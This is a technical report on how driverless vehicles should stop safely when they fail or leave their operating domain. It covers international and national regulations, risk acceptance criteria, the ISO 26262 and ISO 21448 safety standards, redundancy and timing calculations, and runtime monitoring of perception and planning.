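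That last condition matters because, under the proposed list, a stop in the lane is acceptable whether a broken driveshaft forced it or the manufacturer never gave the car the ability to reach a shoulder. The safety case must include an explanation of why the car could do no better.

Canada proposed a modest improvement in September 2026. It would require the ADS to select an MRC as well as attempt to reach it, and would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Selecting implies comparing the options, which is closer to what a good driver does. In the same month, the United Kingdom submitted open questions about how to define the MRC, how to assess its risk and what duties apply after the stop.

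The drafters of the guidance removed a passage on how fallback might differ between ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 vehicles because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they had not fully explored the subject and preferred not to speculate. WP.29 is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027. A new working group, whose first meeting starts on 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to propose amendments to the regulations.

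### Must anyone report a stop in a dangerous place?

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report when an automated driving system (ADS) needed to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) but failed to. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that the rules require no report when a vehicle reaches the MRC in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic occur during the MRC (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, 2026). SAE also noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop.

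In July, the drafting group removed passages about the stopping place from the draft guidance and added a different example of a reportable event, where the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The group postponed deciding what to do when the chosen place may have contributed to a collision with the stationary vehicle.

Other reporting duties may apply to some of these stops. For example, a driverless taxi might stop in its lane just beyond the crest of a hill and stay there for 20 minutes while drivers swerve around it. Under the proposed guidance, what the manufacturer must report depends on the circumstances.

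| What else happened | Is there a report? |
|---|---|
| A computer failure caused the stop | Probably, as a system failure, but the report need not concern the stopping place |
| Fog caused the stop, and nobody hit the taxi | Perhaps none, unless the stop counts as a breach of the driving requirements |
| Another car hit the taxi | Yes, as a collision |
| The fleet's taxis repeatedly stop in such places | Probably, as a repeated departure from the driving requirements |

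According to GlobalAutoRegs, the reporting category for system failures includes a loss of redundancy or a reduced ability to perform the whole DDT, while collisions have their own category. GlobalAutoRegs lists "systematic or repeated deviations" among the proposed examples of breaches of the driving requirements. One of those requirements is to stop in a safe location after leaving the ODD, so an unsafe stop in fog might qualify as a breach, but the manufacturer would first have to accept that the location was unsafe.

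SAE's concern about the missing definition is reasonable, because if each manufacturer decided for itself which places were unsafe, the most candid one might appear to have the worst fleet. But regulators could avoid that problem by asking where each vehicle stopped, in categories such as lane, shoulder or parking space, and judging for themselves whether that place was unsafe.

The information should not be hard to obtain. The European Commission's 2022 rules require an ADS to record when it starts an MRM and when it reaches an MRC, with the reason, time and GPS position. Recording is a much weaker duty than reporting, since investigators may look at the data only after a crash. But a manufacturer could use these records to count its fleet's stops by location without installing anything new.

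Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants reports to include whether the vehicle began moving to an MRC, whether it was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system had failed and whether remote staff were involved. It also asks for the distance driven, which is needed to work out how often stops occur. Fifty stops in traffic lanes over 10,000 kilometres would be a rate 1,000 times higher than fifty over 10 million.

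The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, fears that the UN scheme will duplicate existing reports and fill up with trivial events, such as a vehicle that needs towing only because a light bump has damaged a sensor. This is a reasonable objection to requiring a full incident report for every stop, but a much weaker one to requiring a periodic summary of how many vehicles stopped and where.

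### National rules on fallback

The United States has no federal safety standard that requires a driverless vehicle to reach an MRC. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, if it finds a defect or a breach. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and is taking comments until July 2027. Some of its work on binding rules removes requirements written for human drivers. In 2026, for example, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a gear-position display in automated vehicles without manual controls, which is reasonable but does not affect how such a vehicle stops.

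California goes further by requiring, in its Vehicle Code, that an autonomous vehicle be able to come to a complete stop if the technology fails and the operator does not take control. Manufacturers also need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before deploying vehicles. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) defines a relevant failure as a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system that prevents reliable, sustained driving, so a burst tyre can count as well as a computer failure.

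The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) considers what happens when police divert a driverless lorry from a closed motorway. If the alternative route lies outside the lorry's ODD, the lorry may have to move to an MRC, which could mean stopping close to the incident that the police are trying to clear. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by including likely diversions in the ODD, but it cannot foresee them all.

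Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, is unusually specific about what should trigger a stop. A vehicle must put itself into an MRC when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its approved operating area, or when a technical fault impairs its driving. It must do the same if it could continue only by breaking traffic law, or if it loses its radio link to the people supervising it. These last two requirements may explain why Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons to stop includes traffic violations and radio dead spots.

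The EU's approval rules contain no general duty to stop when the radio link fails, but they leave member states free to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic. Germany's rule ensures that no vehicle drives for long without supervision, but it also makes the mobile network a common cause of failure. An outage could stop every driverless vehicle in a district, including those that were driving well.

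The United Kingdom's law is much more general. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally, with safety judged against the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Parliament left the detailed requirements to later regulations, and the Act prescribes no particular stopping manoeuvre for a vehicle with nobody in charge on board. Those regulations and the conditions of its authorisation will mostly determine whether a British driverless taxi may stop in a live lane.

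China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 automated driving system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and must be able to change lanes during it. The lane-change requirement gives the authorities a specific capability to test and rules out systems that can only brake in their own lane. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules built on the draft global technical regulation but added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

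### What outcome-based rules leave to the manufacturer

Apart from a few specific provisions, such as China's on lane changes, these laws mostly require a safe stop and let the manufacturer work out how to achieve it. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports this approach, and there are good reasons for it. A rule that vehicles must always pull onto the shoulder would not work on a bridge without one. A rule that they must stop within a set number of seconds could force a vehicle to halt on a level crossing that it could still have cleared. The same rules also have to work for a small parking robot and a 40-tonne lorry.

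Two very different responses can both comply with the EU regulation. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h on a country road when each loses one of its lidars. The first brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in its lane after 62 metres and 5.6 seconds. The second slows to 40 km/h and drives another kilometre to a lay-by, which takes about 90 seconds. The first vehicle's occupants could be hit from behind, while the second vehicle puts everyone ahead at risk by driving on with poorer sensing. Either manufacturer could argue that it chose "the safest possible place" given the remaining performance, and the regulation contains no formula that an approval authority could use to decide between them.

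US law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can tell whether their own vehicles comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the draft GTR's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", does not meet this requirement because nobody has defined how well such a driver performs. It also considers the rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions" unachievable. The Alliance still supported adopting the GTR, but would prefer measurable criteria based on particular scenarios.

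Consumer Reports welcomes the safety case but fears that, without independent assessment, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough. The two organisations disagree about how much outside scrutiny manufacturers need, but both object to a human benchmark that nobody can measure. An outside assessor would not solve that problem, because the assessor would be using the same undefined benchmark.

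Regulators could ask for more numbers without dictating the design. The EU already requires manufacturers to document how their systems handle failures, their fallback strategy and the acceptance criteria they used. An authority could require this documentation to include the longest time from detecting a fault to starting the manoeuvre, the greatest distance the vehicle may drive in a degraded state, and the kinds of road on which it can get out of the traffic lane. Manufacturers could still choose different values, but each would have to justify its own, and a test could show whether the vehicle keeps to them.

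## How much risk may remain, and what does that demand of each part?

No driverless vehicle can be free of risk, because sensors miss things, parts wear out and other people drive badly. Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and engineers have to turn that choice into limits on the failure rates and reaction times of the steering, sensors and computers.

Legal texts differ even on whether any risk is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute safety (no risk) from relative safety (a low enough risk). It finds relative notions in the EU and UN rules and in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

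Germany's implementing regulation for driverless vehicles forbids any operation that endangers life and limb, but it also accepts the level of risk typical of local traffic. It further requires a vehicle to be removed from the road immediately if its minimal risk condition (MRC) endangers traffic. Nolte and colleagues call this contradictory, since a minimal risk is still a risk. Read literally, this requirement would mean towing the vehicle after almost every MRC stop in traffic. A court would probably be more lenient, but a manufacturer cannot know in advance how lenient.

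### Four ways to set the limit

| Criterion | What the manufacturer must show | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable service | The overall risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle doing a similar job in the same ODD | EU definition of "unreasonable risk" |
| Positive risk balance | The ADS causes fewer injuries than human drivers do | BMW's Level 3 framework |
| Competent and careful driver | The ADS performs at least as well as such a driver | UN rules and British law |
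| Absolute rate | Harm stays below a fixed number per hour | A footnote to the EU rules, which suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |

The careful driver is a central principle of the UN draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The EU's definition refers only to "a manually driven vehicle", although Nolte and colleagues attribute the careful-driver benchmark to it. Elsewhere, the European Commission's text includes data on careful drivers among the data that manufacturers should consider when they set their own acceptance criteria.

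It matters which human driver the ADS is compared with, because accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Werling and colleagues use invented statistics in which human drivers cause ten deaths per billion hours. Suppose careful drivers would cause only five, and an ADS eight. The ADS would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one, and its death rate would be far below the EU's suggested limit, which is equivalent to 100 deaths per billion hours.

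Whether the ADS achieves a positive risk balance depends on the safety margin. Werling and colleagues multiply its death rate by a safety factor greater than 1 before comparing it with the human rate. The ADS passes with a factor of 1.2, which gives 9.6 deaths, but fails with a factor of 1.5, which gives 12. It must also pass a separate comparison for less serious injuries.

The absolute rate is the easiest to state but crude. The Commission offers it only as an indication, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and lets manufacturers use other measures. Because the rate is per hour, it also allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h would be allowed one death every 200 million kilometres, compared with one every billion for a vehicle averaging 100 km/h.

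An ADS with a poor fallback can still meet any of the four criteria. If five of the eight deaths happen in ordinary driving and three happen because vehicles stop in dangerous places, better stopping could save up to three lives, but the criteria don't require improvement from an ADS that already passes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists another principle, making risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, the manufacturer would have to improve the stops unless the cost was unreasonable.

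The calculated risk also depends on which collisions the manufacturer counts. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that were caused by other people's misconduct and that the system could not have prevented. This is fair for ordinary driving, but it can hide the risk of stopping in bad places. If a driverless taxi stops just beyond a bend and an inattentive driver runs into it, the manufacturer could blame the driver and leave the crash out. The crash should count if the taxi could have stopped somewhere safer.

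### Integrity levels when nobody can intervene

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, contains no explicit limit on deaths or injuries. Engineers instead consider what a malfunction could do in a particular driving situation, and rate each combination on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that people may not survive.
- *Exposure* runs from E1, a very improbable driving situation, to E4, a highly probable one.
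- *Controllability* runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The lowest risks are labelled only QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the level depends on the sum of the three digits, provided that none is zero. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

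The level determines how rigorously engineers must work. For level B software, for example, Werling and colleagues include automatic code analysis and tests that run every line and branch. They note that engineers have no widely accepted way to measure how often software will fail, so the standard prescribes working methods instead. For level D hardware, the standard implies a limit of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

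This scheme assumes a human driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard defines controllability by the "timely reactions of the driver". Without a driver, the obvious rating is C3, which adds two to the total for any event previously rated C1. A malfunction rated S3 and E4 then rises from ASIL B to ASIL D. One rated S2 and E3 rises from QM to ASIL B, so a part that needed only ordinary quality control becomes safety-critical.

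Rating everything C3 is cautious, but it treats a vehicle with an excellent fallback the same as one with none. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work at Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, propose also rating "transferability", the vehicle's ability to pass control safely and in time from its main driving system to a fallback. Their classes run from T0 (seamless transfer) to T3 (no usable fallback).

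A manufacturer claiming a class would have to state the fault, the part of the ODD, the traffic situation, the type of minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and the time available. It would also have to use the cautious end of its statistical estimate. For example, 300 successes in 300 tests support, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 99 per cent, but not 100 per cent.

Shinde and colleagues also compare what a vehicle is designed to achieve with what it can achieve on a given road. Suppose a lorry can normally be relied on to reach the shoulder (T1) but can only stop in its lane on a bridge (T2). The manufacturer would then have to qualify its claim, collect more evidence or exclude such bridges from the ODD. If the difference were two classes, the claim would be invalid for those bridges unless the manufacturer changed the design or the ODD.

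This would be a useful way to report how well fallbacks work. Using a good T rating to lower the main system's integrity level would be riskier, because safety would then depend more on the fallback, which would itself need a high integrity level. The proposal also doesn't specify the success rate required for each class, which would have to be set separately for each type of vehicle and ODD.

### Hazards without a fault

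ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse as well as functional insufficiencies. Engineers set an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, derive targets for different types of scenario, and test and improve the system until it meets them. They keep monitoring it after release.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how a part rated QM can still cause harm. In their Level 2 example, perception software wrongly concludes that a road is suitable for hands-off driving, and the driver lets go of the wheel. Their ISO 26262 analysis rates this event QM because the driver is still responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event needs further risk assessment because it could injure someone severely and is not easy to control. At Level 4 there is no driver to justify the low rating, but some hazards would still be QM because they are rare. For example, an event rated S2 and E1 is QM even at C3, because the ratings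 add up to only 6.

Werling and colleagues argue that the two standards leave a gap between them. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to correct every error they find, which is impossible for perception software because it will always miss something. ISO 21448 allows for some remaining misses and recommends dividing the vehicle's risk limit among its components, but is vague about how to do this.

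There is also disagreement about whether the standards should be separate. ISO 21448 justifies the separation on the grounds that faults and insufficiencies need different remedies. Werling and colleagues agree about the remedies but find that much of the development work is the same, and that keeping two sets of documents consistent takes extra effort. Abbaspour and colleagues prefer to do both analyses side by side. For fallbacks, a single analysis seems better, because a vehicle that can't detect the road has to stop safely whether its camera is broken or fog is blocking its view.

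The gap limits how far redundancy can lower the requirements on each part. Under ISO 26262, two independent parts developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement, but only if each part could meet the requirement alone, which a sensor that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 cannot do. Werling and colleagues therefore had to develop every sensor channel to the original level, even though a fault in one channel alone could not make the car brake wrongly or fail to brake.

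German law requires a driverless vehicle at a junction to keep at least three seconds from a possible collision. A manufacturer may deviate from this after a safety evaluation, for which the regulation accepts ISO 26262 as the state of the art. But ISO 26262 is the wrong standard here because, as Nolte and colleagues observe, leaving too small a gap is a functional insufficiency, which the standard does not cover. In principle, a vehicle with flawless electronics could pass the evaluation and still pull out too close to other traffic.

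### From a blocked lane to a redesign

BMW developed its framework for Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 traffic-jam system. Werling and colleagues explain the framework with simplified examples, so their numbers do not describe the real car. In one example, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path.

They first pair each traffic situation with a dangerous response, whatever its cause. For each pair, they can accept the risk, change the product or set a safety requirement. They accept the risk that a tree falls just in front of the car, which would severely injure someone about six times in ten billion hours. Automatic lane changes appear too difficult for the planned sensors, so they drop that feature. Dropping it would be harder for a driverless taxi, which might then be unable to reach the shoulder.

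For the blocked lane, they set a requirement. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours. If it does not react it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. Werling and colleagues allow one death in a billion hours from this cause, so the highest acceptable chance of failing to react is:

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may therefore fail in only one encounter in two million. The ISO 26262 ratings for the same event are S3, E2 and C3, which give level B, the second lowest. Yet the requirement allows only 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, which ties its levels to failure rates, puts that on the border between its two strictest levels. An integrity level can therefore be a poor guide to how well the sensors must perform.

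No single sensor is reliable enough, so the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of its three sensors detect an obstacle, as in the earlier pedestrian example. An error in one sensor then can't prevent a necessary stop or trigger an unnecessary one. If any one sensor could trigger braking, the car would miss fewer obstacles but brake for every false alarm.

### Two out of three

In the pedestrian example, 1,000 test encounters gave estimated miss rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors miss independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

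*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The first three terms give the chance that each pair misses. Each includes the case where all three sensors miss, so their sum counts that case three times, and the formula has to subtract it twice.

This calculation saves a great deal of testing. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box, engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure instead of 1,000. But the saving depends on independence, as the earlier example of dense spray showed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a much rarer common cause blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The total becomes:

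10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The common cause now accounts for about 90 per cent of the failures. Making every sensor ten times more reliable in other conditions would reduce total failures by only about a tenth, whereas halving the common-cause failures would reduce them by 45 per cent.

With the same miss rates, the car could not meet the blocked-lane requirement either. Its failure rate would be 22 times too high even if the sensors were independent, and more than 200 times too high with the common cause. To meet the requirement, three equally good, independent sensors could each miss at most about one obstacle in 2,450, and common causes would have to be rarer than one in two million.

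### What the simulation revealed

A late detection is less dangerous than a complete miss. If a car travelling at 60 km/h starts braking at 7 m/s² when it is 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. Werling and colleagues therefore record how far away each sensor detects the obstacle. Because two of the three sensors must agree, the car reacts at the middle of the three distances.

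They combine these distances with data on speed, the position of the blocking vehicle and the risk of injury, and simulate 100,000 random encounters. The resulting chance of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the example, human drivers cause such injuries at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all situations, so this scenario alone exceeds the entire limit more than sevenfold.

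A sensitivity analysis then shows that the car's speed contributes most to the risk, and that more accurate braking control would hardly reduce it. Werling and colleagues reject filtering the sensor signals less, because the car would react sooner but also brake for more imaginary obstacles. They also reject a lower top speed, because it would make the system much less useful. The fleet data suggest that vehicles stop between lanes because the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They choose a limit that brings the risk within the risk budget.

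This is a convincing way to find weaknesses, and it would suit a Level 4 vehicle too. But the result covers only the scenarios included, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list. They also assume that a component failure or extreme weather will lead to a takeover or an MRM, and is therefore very unlikely to coincide with a blocked lane.

At Level 4 that assumption needs checking, because the vehicle has to drive during the MRM itself. Suppose it performs one MRM every 1,000 hours and takes 90 seconds to reach a lay-by. At the rate in BMW's example, it would meet a blocked lane during one MRM in 2,000. If its damaged sensors missed the obstacle one time in ten, and one in ten of the resulting crashes was fatal, there would be five deaths per billion hours. That is five times the total Werling and colleagues allow for blocked lanes, so a driverless vehicle's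 fallback needs separate hazard scenarios.

### The time allowed to handle a fault

A requirement for a component usually needs a time limit as well as a failure rate. For example, a driverless vehicle may be travelling at 60 km/h round a bend with a 200-metre radius when its main steering control fails and the wheels straighten. This example starts from the EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the other figures are illustrative.

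Suppose the manufacturer reserves one per cent of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, for steering failures on bends. The vehicle spends a tenth of its time on such bends, every complete loss of steering there causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. For situations that last some time, Werling and colleagues multiply the share of driving time by the failure rate and by the chances of a collision and an injury. Solving for the failure rate gives:

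10⁻⁹ / (0.1 × 1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The vehicle may therefore lose its steering completely only once in ten million hours. If a backup takes over in time in 99 per cent of cases, the main steering control may fail as often as once in 100,000 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles working ten hours a day, the main control would then fail every ten days. Supporting the 99 per cent figure would take about 300 tests without a failure.

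The remaining one per cent has to cover every reason the backup might not work. If the backup also fails once in 100,000 hours, and the vehicle checks it only every 1,000 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The backup is therefore unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, which uses up half the allowance. If both steering controls depend on one power supply that fails once in ten million hours, that alone uses up the entire budget.

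The time limit comes from the bend. ISO 26262 uses the term fault-tolerant time interval for the time between a fault and the harm it could lead to if nothing intervenes. In the earlier example of this bend, the car had 0.85 metres to spare on each side and crossed the edge of its lane after 1.1 seconds. The backup must act sooner than that, because the car is already drifting outwards and takes time to straighten up. A simplified formula for the latest moment at which the backup must be steering is:

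*t* = √(2*m* / (*a*(1 + *a*/*b*)))

Here *m* is the 0.85 metres to spare, and *a* is the sideways acceleration needed to follow the bend, which is the speed squared divided by the radius, or 1.39 m/s². *b* is the extra sideways acceleration the backup can provide. If *b* is 1.5 m/s², the backup must be in control within 0.8 seconds. Engineers might allow 0.3 seconds to detect the fault, 0.1 to switch over and 0.2 for the backup motor to build up force, which leaves 0.2 in reserve.

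Shinde and colleagues propose that manufacturers record how long the vehicle takes to detect a fault, start the fallback and reach the MRC. Their definition of transferability requires the vehicle to reach the MRC or another safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. In this example it cannot reach the MRC in time, because braking at 4 m/s² to a stop takes 4.2 seconds. The definition works here only if driving under backup control already counts as a safe state.

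The backup must then keep working until the vehicle stops. Over a 90-second drive to a lay-by, a backup that fails once in 100,000 hours has about a one in four million chance of failing. Driving a little further to a better stopping place therefore adds almost no risk from random steering failures.

Speed and grip have a much larger effect. On a slippery road, where the backup can add only 0.5 m/s², the time limit falls from 0.8 seconds to less than 0.6. At 30 km/h on the original road, it rises to 2 seconds. If engineers can't speed up fault detection, they can have the vehicle take bends more slowly, especially in the rain.

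## How does the vehicle detect that it can no longer drive as intended?

In the steering example, the backup had to be in control within 0.8 seconds, and engineers allowed only 0.3 seconds of that for detecting the fault. A dead motor usually shows up that quickly, but a lens that slowly mists over may go unnoticed for an hour, and a scene unlike anything in the training data may never be detected as a fault. Driverless vehicles therefore need several kinds of monitor, meaning software or electronics that check the ADS while it drives.

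| Layer | What the monitor compares | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Component self-test | A part's condition with its normal range | An overheating computer |
| Cross-check | One sensor's output with another's | A lorry that only the camera reports |
| Plausibility check | A planned path with physical and safety limits | A bend taken too fast for the grip |
| ODD monitoring | Current conditions with permitted ones | Fog beyond the declared limit |
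| Anomaly detection | Sensor data with the training data | A person lying in the road |

### Self-tests and their substitutes

The simplest self-test is a heartbeat, a short message that a computer sends at fixed intervals. If the messages stop, another computer raises the alarm. If a message is due every 50 milliseconds and the alarm follows three missed messages, detection takes about 0.15 seconds, half the time allowed in the steering example. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, suggest running this check on redundant hardware, since a computer that has failed completely cannot report its own failure. Their work on Level 4 prototypes also covers partial losses, such as those caused by sun glare, overheating, or a plastic bag over a camera lens.

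A vehicle often cannot measure what safety engineers most want to know. For example, it cannot measure how likely its software is to miss a pedestrian on a crossing, because it cannot count the pedestrians it has missed. Schubert and colleagues therefore propose indirect measures. One is to have several separately trained neural networks analyse the same image, since strong disagreement between them suggests that the result is unreliable. Time of day, weather and speed also help to predict how well perception is working. The paper does not cover how bad a reading must be before the vehicle reacts. This threshold is difficult to choose because it determines both how many faults the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises.

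### Comparing one sensor with another

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a cross-check between a camera and a lidar. Each sensor has its own AI software, which produces a list of objects. The monitor then works through these steps:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle, size and braking ability.
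2. It ignores objects outside the zone.
3. It discards detections that are too old, because the two sensors deliver data at different rates. If an old detection never found a match, it counts as a disagreement.
4. It compares the type, distance, width and height of the remaining objects, and pairs those that differ by less than set thresholds.
5. It reports an inconsistency if any object has no partner.

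The researchers tested this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. When they placed a wooden dummy where only the lidar could detect it, the monitor reported an inconsistency only if the dummy was inside the zone. It also correctly accepted a traffic light that both sensors detected. These three static tests show that the logic works, but they don't measure how often it would fail in traffic.

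When two sensors disagree, the vehicle can't tell which one is wrong, so it can only treat both as suspect. With a third sensor, it can follow the majority, as in BMW's pedestrian example.

### Checking the planned path

Checking a path is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose the ADS plans to take a bend with a 40-metre radius at 50 km/h. The bend requires a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², but a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows only 3.9 m/s². A few lines of code can reject this path without interpreting the scene.

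*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) reviews several designs built on this idea. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches from a high-performance controller to a more dependable one as the system approaches an unsafe state. In Certified Control, a variant, the main controller must supply evidence that each proposed action is safe, and a monitor blocks or replaces any action whose evidence is inadequate.

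Such checks depend on the information they receive. If perception has missed a pedestrian, a path straight through that person looks clear. Checking the perceived scene as well is a partial remedy. SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, includes rules that test whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. These rules could reject a pedestrian who appears to move ten metres in a tenth of a second, but they would not reveal one whom perception had missed.

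### Watching the edge of the ODD

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for driverless lorries running between hubs. The argument assumes that a vehicle on open roads will sometimes leave its ODD, and divides the case for a safe response into three claims: the vehicle measures the conditions correctly, recognises that they are no longer permitted, and then performs an MRM. Even if a lorry had a perfect rain sensor, the second claim could still be false if someone had entered the wrong rainfall limit.

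An unnoticed ODD exit can be dangerous even if the vehicle seems to be driving normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a hypothetical ADS that can still drive but can no longer perform an MRM. If an error then occurs, whether the vehicle stops safely may depend on luck.

The same paper points out that a vehicle near a sharp limit, such as 90 per cent humidity, might switch rapidly between being inside and outside its ODD. Engineers commonly deal with this with two thresholds. For example, the vehicle might count as outside its ODD above 90 per cent, and as inside again only below 85 per cent.

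It is even better for the vehicle to react before it reaches the limit. Ferreira and Fallahi cite research in which ODD monitoring restricts how the vehicle drives while performance is still safe. To do this, the vehicle must estimate how close it is to a limit and how quickly conditions are changing.

The limits of the ODD may also differ from those of the AI software, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out in a study of aircraft landing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A European sign half covered with snow might be inside the ODD but rare in the training data, so the car could misread it while within every declared limit.

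*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tries to bring the two kinds of limit closer together. Its monitor learns from a training data set the conditions in which an object detector works reliably, and expresses them as rules that people can read. An engineer can then spot an absurd rule before the monitor is used on the road. But the monitor can only learn about conditions that the data describe.

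### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Anomaly detectors look for unfamiliar scenes without needing a list of them. One common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers train the network to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. It should then reconstruct familiar scenes more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a reconstruction error above a threshold counts as an anomaly. A related method, GANomaly, instead compares the compressed versions of the original and the reconstruction.

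Habib and colleagues note that researchers had mostly tested such methods on very simple images, such as single handwritten digits. A street contains many objects in changing light and weather, so "normal" is much harder to define.

An object can also be unfamiliar without being dangerous. A bus in a new colour may trigger an alarm although the vehicle would have avoided it anyway. Conversely, an ordinary-looking pedestrian may be hard to detect against a dark hedge.

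### From a faulty part to a lost ability

Losing half a radar's range may matter a great deal on a motorway but hardly at all in a car park. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish diagnosing individual parts from monitoring the whole system to determine how a fault affects the driving. They argue that even a vehicle with a backup for everything would need some system-level monitoring, because it could still leave its ODD.

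A vehicle can use skill and ability graphs to detect that it can no longer drive as intended. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) defines a skill as an activity the vehicle must carry out, and an ability as how well it can do so in its present state and situation. During design, engineers draw a skill graph with arrows from each skill to the skills it depends on, and no loops. While the vehicle drives, measurements turn this into an ability graph, in which a loss of ability in one skill spreads to the skills that depend on it.

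Some authors swap the two terms. *How to Drive* (Pfab, Gehrke and Diermeyer, 2024) uses an ability graph for design and a skill graph for monitoring, and attributes the inconsistency to translations from German. The 2017 paper corrects the same reversal in earlier work by some of its authors. Other authors avoid the confusion by calling both "capabilities".

*A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) always places acquiring sensor data and controlling actuators at the lowest level of its skill graphs. In an invented example for the skill "keep distance", a car travels at 80 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², so it must detect a stationary vehicle 84 metres ahead. If slush covers the radar and cuts its range from 150 metres to 60, the radar can no longer detect the vehicle in time.

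| Ability | Depends on | Radar working | Radar degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire radar data | – | 150 m | 60 m |
| Acquire camera data | – | 90 m | 90 m |
| Perceive vehicle ahead | Radar and camera data | 90 m, score 1 | 60 m, score 0.71 |
| Estimate own speed | Wheel sensors | 1 | 1 |
| Control speed | Motor and brakes | 1 | 1 |
| Keep distance | The previous three abilities | 1 | 0.71 |

The perception score is the available range divided by the required 84 metres, up to a maximum of 1, and here it falls to 0.71. The score for "keep distance" is the lowest score among the abilities it needs, so it also falls to 0.71. If the car slows to 65 km/h, the required range drops to 59 metres and the perception score returns to 1, so the car can still keep its distance.

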